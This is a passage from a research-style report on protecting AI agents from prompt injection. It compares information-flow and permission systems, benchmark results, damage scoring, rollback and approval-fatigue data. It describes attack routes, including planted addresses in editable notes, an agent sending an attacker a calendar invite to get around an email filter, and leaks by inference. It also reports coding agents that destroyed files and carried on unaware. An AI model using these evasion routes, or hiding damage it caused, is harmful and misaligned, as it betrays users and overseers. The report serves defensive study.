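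Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no program may change anything above its own level. An assistant that read a stranger's email would drop to the email's level under the first rule, and the second rule would then stop it from making a payment.

Information-flow labels, from Dorothy Denning's 1976 work, apply similar reasoning to each piece of data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Labels can also list who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cath may read one document, and Ben, Cath and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cath may read a summary of both.

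### One task in three systems

Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to send a report to the address in a set of meeting notes that outsiders can edit. An attacker could add an instruction to send the payroll file too, or replace the address with their own. The second attack is harder to stop because the worker did ask the assistant to use whatever address it found in the notes.

**CaMeL**, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, separates planning from reading. A model that sees only the worker's request writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address, open the report, send it. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address. Because the first model writes the program before anything opens the notes, an instruction in the notes cannot add a step. The software running the program also tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. Before sending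 the report, the software checks the tags, which show that the recipient's address came from notes that outsiders can edit. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the software blocks the report or asks the worker to confirm.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents **FIDES**, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES puts untrusted text into a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model can't see. The planning model can use an isolated model to find the address, but the answer goes into another untrusted variable. When the planning model then tries to send the email, FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the message body. The planted address fails that check. If the planning model opens the variable to read the address itself, FIDES treats the whole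 conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions from then on. A separate rule can block the email because the attacker isn't on the list of people allowed to read the report.

FIDES can also make untrusted text safer to use by limiting the isolated model to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list, so that its answer can't contain a hostile instruction. If the worker only sends reports to three partners, the policy could accept a choice among those three. An attacker could then at worst cause the report to go to the wrong partner.

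Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call but doesn't track where the arguments came from. A language model writes the first rules from the worker's request, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model may propose new rules after later tool results. A solver, software that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval, but Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions.

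The first set of rules determines how Progent handles the planted address. If those rules allowed no email until the assistant knew the address, allowing email to the attacker would expand its permissions, and whoever approves the change could refuse. But if they allowed the report to go to any address, restricting it to the attacker's address would count as tightening them, so Progent would apply the new rule without asking and then block the genuine address.

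| System | Instruction to send the payroll file | Planted address |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The program has no such step | The check before sending rejects an untrusted recipient |
| FIDES | The planning model doesn't see it unless it opens the variable | The check before sending rejects an untrusted recipient |
| Progent | No rule allows the call | Someone has to refuse the new rule, and nothing stops the address if the first rules allowed any recipient |

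CaMeL and FIDES would also reject a genuine address from the same notes, because they check where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The worker then has to confirm it, so detection still depends on a person, but she has to check only one address instead of a page of text that may hide an instruction anywhere.

### The original results

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. The first results used models that are now old and attacks researchers had written in advance. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

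Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little loss of usefulness, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The initial rules, without later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When a careful person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero, and only 6 percent of updates needed that person's approval.

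Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks fairly well. It lowered the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent against Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8 to 0.3 percent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. In both cases it stopped more than 90 percent of the attacks that got past the model, whereas the probes in Anthropic's coding and desktop tests stopped between 28 and 70 percent of those that got past the two Opus models. The comparison is loose because the attacks and tasks differ, but Progent's larger effect is what one would expect if rules on tool calls share fewer weaknesses with the model than a second detector does.

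Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successes against an undefended agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none once they enforced rules based on labels. They also measured how many ordinary tasks each version finished, as a percentage:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
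| FIDES with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the rules to an ordinary agent halved its average completion rate across the four settings, from 84 to 42 percent, because a single outside message makes the whole conversation untrusted. Hiding such messages in variables raised the average to only 50 percent. FIDES did worse than the simpler design in the travel tasks, since many travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 percent. Better models may therefore reduce the number of tasks lost to restrictions, as well as making attacks rarer.

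### Adaptive tests

Fixed attacks had made many input defences look much stronger than they were, so Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written for it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The adapted attack described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to get the model that updates Progent's rules to allow it. This attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

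The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that it wasn't very good. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its mild wording also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three settings the agent ignored every attack even without Progent, so the averages depend on the other two. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

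*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. Its attacker is a language model that writes an injection, is told how often it worked, and revises it, for six rounds. It isn't told which defence it faces. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, its attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time with no defence and 7.7 percent with Progent. Progent was one of five defences that had held the standard attack to a very low success rate on this agent. The adaptive attacker did better than the standard attack against the other four, but not against Progent. Against PIGuard, a scanner, the success rate rose from 0 to 28.0 percent.

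DRIFT, another permission system, rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent. It plans the permitted actions in advance but also uses a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to mislead that model. CaMeL and a newer system called ROPE rely on where a value came from, which rewording an email doesn't change. Ma and colleagues developed ROPE, so someone else should repeat that part of the test. The attack was also fairly light, with six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. An attacker who had studied a product's rules could look for harmful actions that the rules permit.

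*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports tests in which Progent reduced attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool almost to zero. Progent was little better than no defence when planted text instead changed an account number or a filename in a call that the user had asked for. This result matters more to a company than another cleverly worded attack that fails, because changing one number in an invoice takes no special skill.

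### Tasks that change along the way

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. A system that fixes the plan in advance therefore loses little on this benchmark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require new decisions along the way. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

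| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard (scanner) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (scanner) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign (trained model) | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models that Li and colleagues report in most detail, because it writes its whole program before seeing any pages. Progent completed 3 to 25 percent. Agents in these tasks have about 33 tools on average, and Progent often assigned the wrong permissions. These errors added up over a long task until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. DRIFT adapts better but still depends on its first plan.

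The test is somewhat unfair to permission systems because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, and these systems are partly designed to refer doubtful steps to a person. Detectors can be just as obstructive, as PIGuard was when it treated helpful instructions as attacks. Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but only against a fixed attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks on it succeeded 96 percent of the time.

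This difference between benchmarks is large when converted to dollars using the invented figures from the earlier calculations. A blocked task cost $30 and attacks cost an average of $2 per task, so stopping every attack would save $200 per 100 tasks. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that Progent lost at most 7 tasks in 100, or $210, which is about as much as it could save. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it lost about 47, or $1,400. Progent could therefore be worth buying for a team with predictable work but not for one whose tasks keep changing.

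### Counting approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think that comparisons like these are also unfair because they set a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that, in practice, nobody would allow to work alone. GitHub's coding assistant, for instance, can read files freely but asks the user before most other actions. If an unprotected agent finishes 84 percent of its tasks only because somebody approves every payment and email, the comparison should count those approvals against the agent.

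Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals. An ordinary agent needs one for every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs one only when it can't show that the action complies with the policy. On AgentDojo, even basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. They then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planning model takes the rules into account to avoid breaking them. It completed up to 9 percent more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

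PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, a worker can vouch for the email once and avoid ten separate approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, she has authorised that too. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals with no attack present and assumed that people would give them correctly, so their figures measure how much interruption the design avoids, but not how often a tired user would vouch for a hostile email. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent shortcut for declaring private data public, because whether it may be shared usually depends on the situation.

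### Who writes the rules

A phone app's developer can list in advance the permissions it needs, but an agent's permissions have to change with each new request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a comment on GitLab issue 745 saying the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by now it has read text that outsiders wrote. Clearing the conversation would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

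Having a model write the rules, as Progent does, saves a lot of work but reintroduces a component that can make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that planted text could lead the model to loosen them. The solver in the current version largely addresses the second problem, since rules can't be loosened without approval, but it can't judge whether they should be. On ASB, a second benchmark, the attack success rate was 3.9 percent with model-written rules and zero with human-written ones. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the model-written rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

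Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that restricts a browser agent by checking the requests that the browser sends to websites, instead of the agent's clicks and typing. A rule about clicks at certain points on a screen would fail as soon as the page changed, but a request to post a comment looks much the same however the agent clicked the button.

Label systems have a similar weakness in deciding which data to trust. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is a sensible way to test whether the rules work when the labels are right, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployable version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Hostile text that a user pastes in also gets the wrong label, because it arrives as part of the user's request.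 Treating everything unlabelled as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more work until someone had labelled the company's data.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, warned against what he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can be tricked into leaking private data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, and a team can apply that simple rule even if it can't maintain detailed ones.

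Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published that October, covers more than leaks. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants the company to have a person supervise the agent or use some other reliable check. The office worker's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, searches the company's files, and sends mail and payments. The company could let it read everything but only write drafts. It could also use one assistant for outside mail and another, which never sees that mail, for payments. Someone with a list of the agent's tools and data sources can check either arrangement without knowing about prompt injection. But the rule applies to one session at a time, so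 it doesn't stop an attack that persists in the assistant's saved notes.

Willison objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change things is already unsafe, even without private data. Suppose an agent reads public comments on a company's website and can edit the site's pages. A hostile comment could make it replace the customer service number with a fraudster's. Meta could answer that the website is a sensitive system, so this agent has all three properties. But nearly any system worth changing is sensitive in that sense, so the rule would come close to forbidding any agent from both reading untrusted input and making changes. Willison seems to be right, and Biba's rules lead to the same conclusion, because they forbid an agent that has read an untrusted comment from changing a trusted page.

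FIDES enforces something like Willison's stricter version, but only after untrusted text has entered the conversation. For example, the assistant can pay invoices until it opens a stranger's email. This allows more work than removing the payment tool altogether, but it requires labelling the data.

### Harm within the rules

Some attacks need only the actions that the user asked for. For example, two of AgentDojo's attacks try to make an agent book a particular hotel. Shi and colleagues left them out of their tests, arguing that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could put false information in it, which would fool a person too. That is a fair reason to exclude these attacks from a test of permissions, but they can still cause an agent to book the wrong hotel for the user.

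Text causes similar problems. Costa and colleagues mention an email that tells the isolated model to write an empty summary. FIDES lets the planning model send that summary on, because the recipient is trusted and the message body doesn't have to be. It would also allow a summary that wrongly says a supplier has changed its bank details. The CaMeL paper also places such attacks outside its scope. A company could require the message body to be trusted too, but then its assistant couldn't summarise outside email for anyone. Only a detector or an attentive reader can catch the false summary, but a cap on payments would limit the company's losses if neither did.

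The hardest leaks to block are those in which the agent never copies private data. Suppose the worker asks her assistant to check a confidential budget and request a quote from an expensive venue if the budget is above £10,000, or from a cheap one otherwise. The venue that gets the request learns something about the budget, even though the request contains no figure from it. FIDES stops direct copying but not this kind of inference. To prevent it, the system would have to forbid every action visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used an error the attacker deliberately triggered.

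This kind of leak is slow if each visible action answers one yes-or-no question. An attacker would need about 20 answers to learn a six-digit salary and far more to reconstruct a payroll file. Limiting the assistant's outside requests per task would therefore keep most such leaks small, even if nobody notices them.

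## Experiments on measuring and undoing damage

Most of the tests described so far record only whether each attack succeeded. Saving a misleading draft and deleting the repository that holds a company's source code each count as one success. A limit that turned every deletion into a bad draft would prevent nearly all the harm but leave the attack success rate unchanged. To judge barriers on the right-hand side of the bow-tie, researchers need to measure how much damage a successful attack does and how much of that damage is reversible.

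### Grading harmful actions

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst action an agent took in each test from 0 to 6. Levels 0 and 1 cover runs with no harmful action and attempts that a control blocked. Level 2 is a reversible change that affects only the user, and level 3 is an irreversible one. Level 4 is an action that affects another person or shared data, level 5 is one that gives somebody lasting access, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

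In one test, GPT-4o mini worked on AgentDojo's office tasks with a filter that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email. The attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over 55 runs. But in one of those runs, the agent created a calendar event containing the attacker's message and invited the attacker's address to it. The benchmark counted the run as safe because it checked only for an email.

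Another defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. It lowered the attack success rate from 48 to 40 percent, but the number of runs that reached level 5 or 6 rose from one to three out of 50. These counts are too small to show that spotlighting makes the worst attacks more common, but they illustrate how a falling success rate could hide such a change.

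The scale does not account for the value of the data, so emailing a stranger the canteen menu and emailing them the payroll file are both level 4.

### The Blast Radius Score

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that takes the value of the data into account. Its simulated environments cover email, document search, a code repository and a registry of outside tools. The attacks include ordinary indirect injection, instructions hidden in a tool's description, malicious tools that interfere with trusted ones, and hostile messages that one agent passes to another. Fixed code compares the state of the environment before and after each run. It counts only changes that took effect, so the agent's account of what it did can't alter the result.

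The benchmark's Blast Radius Score has four components: how sensitive the affected resource is, how serious the action is, how far the effects spread, and how much recovery costs. A small example with invented ratings from 1 to 5 shows how such a score could work:

| Result of the attack | Sensitivity | Impact | Spread | Recovery cost | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading draft, not sent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
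| Deleted repository | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 120 | 14 |
| Payroll file sent to a stranger | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 300 | 17 |

Suppose two agents each fail 4 of 20 tests, an attack success rate of 20 percent. One agent writes four misleading drafts. The other writes two such drafts, deletes a repository and leaks the payroll file. If we multiply the ratings for each failure and add the results, the agents score 4 and 422. If the company had a good backup of the repository, the rating for its recovery cost might fall from 4 to 1, and the second agent's score would drop to 332 with no change in the attack success rate.

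In DamageFlow's pilot study of 80 scenarios, two agents with the same 20 percent attack success rate had Blast Radius Scores that differed by a factor of 89. This shows that agents with equal success rates can do very unequal damage, but it is weak evidence about how large the difference usually is. If all 80 scenarios counted towards the rate, each agent failed in 16 of them, and a single very damaging failure could account for almost the whole gap. The ratio also depends on the formula. In the invented example, adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would reduce the second agent's score from about 106 times the first agent's to 2.4 times. A company therefore can't treat the factor of 89 as a ratio of dollar losses when it calculates expected loss.

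*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sensibly proposes that, in such cases, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Here, a company would still need evidence about its own tools and data, and about attackers who had studied its defences.

### BlastGuard and estimates made in advance

The same paper proposes a defence called BlastGuard. It turns the user's request into a narrow set of permissions and tracks where untrusted text goes, much like the permission systems in the previous section. Before a tool call changes anything, BlastGuard does a dry run to work out the call's effects without carrying them out, then checks them against its policy. It also issues scoped tokens (credentials that work only for particular operations) and keeps a log for reversing changes.

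If the office worker asked her assistant to delete last year's drafts, a dry run might show that the command would also delete signed contracts. A token limited to the drafts folder would protect contracts stored elsewhere, even if the dry run missed them. If the contracts were in the drafts folder too and were deleted, she would have to use the log to recover them.

In the pilot, BlastGuard reduced unauthorised damage and kept 87.5 percent of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. If that means losing one task in eight, it would cost $375 per 100 tasks at the earlier hypothetical cost of $30 per blocked task. Stopping every attack in that example would save only $200. BlastGuard would make more sense for an agent that can delete repositories than for one that writes drafts.

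The benchmark also scores the damage a blocked call would have done. A company could use scores like these to find out which of its limits prevent serious harm and which mostly interrupt work.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) offers a more precise formula for agents that repair online services. Before an agent acts, a simulation estimates

B = sum of w(s) × p(s)

over the services within three links of the one the agent wants to change. Here w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the fraction of the simulated period in which the service runs badly. If a repair would disrupt a service of weight 0.5 for 20 percent of the time and one of weight 0.3 for 10 percent, B would be 0.10 plus 0.03, or 0.13. The formula counts slow responses and errors, so quietly copying a customer database might score close to zero. A good estimate of disruption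 is therefore no substitute for controls on data.

### Ways of undoing an action

Developers have several methods for making an agent's actions reversible:

- A snapshot is a copy of the state before a change, which someone can restore later.
- Version control keeps successive versions of files, so that someone can reverse one change without losing the others.
- Delayed commitment holds a change in a temporary area until a person approves it or a waiting period ends.
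- A compensating action offsets an effect that nobody can erase, as a refund does for a charge.
- An action log records what the agent did. It reverses nothing by itself, but without it a person may not know what to reverse.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build agents around undo. They designed a runtime, the software that executes an agent's actions, and argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to review the code or command beforehand. The runtime, GoEx, would therefore let an agent act, show the user the outcome and offer to undo it. For instance, it could save a copy of an email before deleting it, so that the user could reverse the deletion. A user could also ask for a group of actions to be atomic, so that if one failed, the system would return to its state before any of them.

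Patil and colleagues recognised that some actions, such as sending email, can't be undone. For these they used "damage confinement", for example by letting the agent read messages but not send them. They also warned that feedback can arrive after other work already depends on the mistake.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that uses undo as the last of several defences. The language model runs in one process and can only propose actions. A separate process checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. Before that process overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves a snapshot that the agent can't alter. A user can then order a rollback. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If it deletes the oldest first, a misled agent might be able to get a valuable one deleted by making a hundred trivial changes.

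Fokou tested the system by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model and sending 280 harmful actions straight to the checks. With the default settings, the checks stopped 277 of them and blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. Of the three that got through, one deleted a temporary file, which a snapshot could restore. Another sent data to a plausible-looking web address, and the third listed the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Restoring a snapshot would not reverse the last two actions. Fokou measured blocking, false alarms and delay, but not how often a rollback works or how long it takes.

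### Which actions can someone undo?

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, divide the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The common actions of an office assistant fit these classes roughly as follows:

| Action | Class | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Reversible if an earlier version exists | Restore that version | Decisions people made from the bad version |
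| Database write | Reversible or compensatable | Reverse the entry or restore a snapshot | Effects on other systems, or the loss of newer entries |
| Payment | Compensatable | Cancel it or obtain a refund | The whole loss, if the recipient refuses or has moved the money |
| Sent email | Irreversible after any sending delay | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient has read or copied |
| Disclosed secret | Irreversible | Replace a password, or limit further use | The disclosure, and anything the attacker did in the meantime |

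An action's reversibility class depends on the system as well as the action. Owiredu-Ashley counts deleting a file in AgentDojo as irreversible because the simulated drive cannot restore deleted files. Adding text to a file is also irreversible there, but Owiredu-Ashley notes that it would be reversible on a drive that kept old versions. A company can therefore move some actions to a more reversible class by paying for storage. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes makes sending it reversible during that time.

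An action can look reversible when its main effect isn't. Owiredu-Ashley classes creating a calendar event as reversible because the user can delete it. But in the run that got around the email filter, the attacker could have read the message in the invitation before anyone deleted the event.

### Why disclosure needs a limit in advance

Restoring files doesn't help after a leak, because a copy of the data remains outside the company's control. Changing a leaked password can stop an attacker from using it again, but the company can't make a stolen payroll file useless in the same way. Undo therefore has to be combined with egress control, or with permissions that keep the agent from reading the data.

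*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a small experiment on how these controls affect ordinary work. Without protection, 7 of 14 attack runs caused harm. A restrictive sandbox reduced that to none, but it also blocked two legitimate uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks. When the researchers opened an approved channel for uploads, the agent completed all eight, but both attacks that used the channel leaked sensitive content through it. Adding a check for complete lines of sensitive text stopped both leaks, and the agent still completed all eight tasks.

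This check is a detecting barrier, so an attacker might get past it by rewording or encoding the text. The sandbox didn't have that weakness, but it caused two of eight tasks to fail. There were too few runs for either result to give a reliable rate. The results suggest that a company should still treat an approved destination as a risk, even if it can restore every file on its own computers.

### How often recovery works

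Researchers have tested attacks on agents far more than recovery from them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, classified 435 works and found only 27 with any way to roll back decisions. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey doesn't cover all published work, but its searches specifically targeted rollback, so the shortage probably isn't just the result of missed papers.

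Sah and colleagues' UndoBench, published a few months later, measures how well agents recover from faults rather than attacks. In a typical test, an agent charges a customer and the payment service completes the charge, but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that simply tries again charges the customer twice. Two small Llama models finished 83.5 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. In cases where they could do the task, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7 percent of the time.

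Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. On four tasks that could fail at different stages, their recovery rates depended mainly on when the fault occurred:

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check the state, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

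All the successes in the middle row came from one task, in which the agent could see how far the change had gone and had a way to finish it. When confirmations were lost, changing the payment service and other tools worked better than changing the agent. When the researchers gave every request a unique label and made the server ignore repeats, the newer models recovered 97.2 percent of the time across 12 tasks and caused no duplicates.

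UndoBench defines recovery as finishing the task correctly, not reversing an attack. Its results still matter for undoing damage because issuing a refund or restoring a database entry is also a tool call. If the confirmation of a refund gets lost, an agent might refund the same customer twice. The undo procedure should be tested before an attack, including what happens if it stops halfway.

Recovery is much easier when the developer controls everything the agent can change. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), a rollback restored both the conversation and the tools to their state at the start of the interrupted turn. After tool failures late in a task, the agent reached 27 or 29 of 30 goals correctly, depending on the type of rollback. Sah and colleagues left snapshots out of their main comparison partly because an agent's developer can't take a snapshot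 of somebody else's payment service.

Recovering from an attack requires restoring the conversation as well as the files. If hostile text stays in the conversation, the agent may repeat an action that someone has just undone. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting the agent's information doesn't repair changes it has already made. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the conversation and files together and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt so that the agent can learn from it. These notes help after an ordinary mistake, but after an injection they could preserve the hostile instruction. The system also relies mainly on the agent to start the recovery, which a misled agent may not do.

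### Noticing the damage in time

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases with information about recovery, 31 percent were easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort and 40 percent involved some permanent loss. Public reports probably include too many dramatic cases, so these aren't the odds for an average mistake. Prompt injection was involved in only 21 of the 290 cases, which supports the earlier point that limits are also useful against agents' own errors.

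Among the cases with information about the user, 83 percent of users noticed the harm immediately, 10 percent noticed it later, and 8 percent remained unaware. Most of the cases where users remained unaware involved silent credential theft. The agents noticed harm less often than the users did. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

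Ordinary version control would have helped with only some of this damage. It tracks selected files within a project, but 42 percent of the harmful cases reached files outside the project. An agent can also delete the folder that holds the project's history. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can also ask the user for permission before a command opens a sensitive file.

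Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and considered the changes normal in the other three. In one of those three, the command copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the job. The user could still reject those changes, but the experiment didn't measure how many users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of files.

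The fraction of damage that undo removes is roughly the product of three numbers: how much of the damage is reversible, how much of that someone notices in time, and how much of that the recovery procedure restores. If these were 80, 90 and 95 percent, undo would remove about 68 percent of the damage. If people noticed only half of the reversible damage in time, undo would remove 38 percent, and perfect recovery would raise that only to 40 percent.

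When software acts quickly, there may be only seconds to limit the damage. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart-home test in which a bad schedule entry led to harmful commands to the lamps. More of those commands began within seconds of the alert, while a control command to the busiest site could take 2.3 seconds to arrive. Stopping the agent that wrote the entry wasn't enough, because other agents had already read it.

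In an office, the delay is more likely to be weeks. Suppose an assistant changes a supplier's account number on Monday and pays an invoice on Wednesday, and the supplier asks about the missing money a month later. Restoring Monday's database would erase a month of legitimate orders, so an employee would have to use the action log to find and correct the changed account number. The correction might take a few minutes, but it wouldn't recover the payment.

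## What deployed products show

Companies that sell agents can measure whether people keep reading an agent's warnings after the first few weeks and how often a safeguard interrupts ordinary work, which laboratory tests can't show. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published fairly detailed figures, mostly about their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each company chose what to measure and publish about its own product, so outside tests deserve extra weight where they exist.

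### Asking the user first

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and can use its files, command line and network connection. At launch, it read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of these requests and showed signs of fatigue within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

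A high approval rate can't by itself prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who studies every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 percent. Someone who refuses 7 percent at random will approve 93 percent, including 93 percent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual requests. But people may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the gap doesn't reliably measure attention either.

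Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar Python rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Prompts that appear too often can therefore protect people less than rare ones, because people find ways to stop them.

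Gomes and McPeak make the same argument about Cursor, another coding tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. All three companies had a commercial reason to stress fatigue, because they were promoting an automated reviewer to replace the prompts, but Anthropic also tested for fatigue directly.

It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the research company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The published counts imply this breakdown:

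| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If the testers' failures had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Keeping the testers as a second check behind auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent.

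Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked fastest may also have reached more requests. Because they were working in a test environment, they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose production database is at risk would probably refuse more often, but reaching 89 percent would take about five times the early rate.

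Experienced users seem to rely less on approval prompts and more on interrupting the agent. New users let Claude Code run without approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic reports that experienced users do so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. Interrupting works for slow mistakes, such as a misguided rewrite of a program, but is little use against a command that sends out a password file in under a second. The user also has to notice that the agent is doing something wrong, which becomes harder as its commands get longer and several agents work at once.

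### Three kinds of isolation

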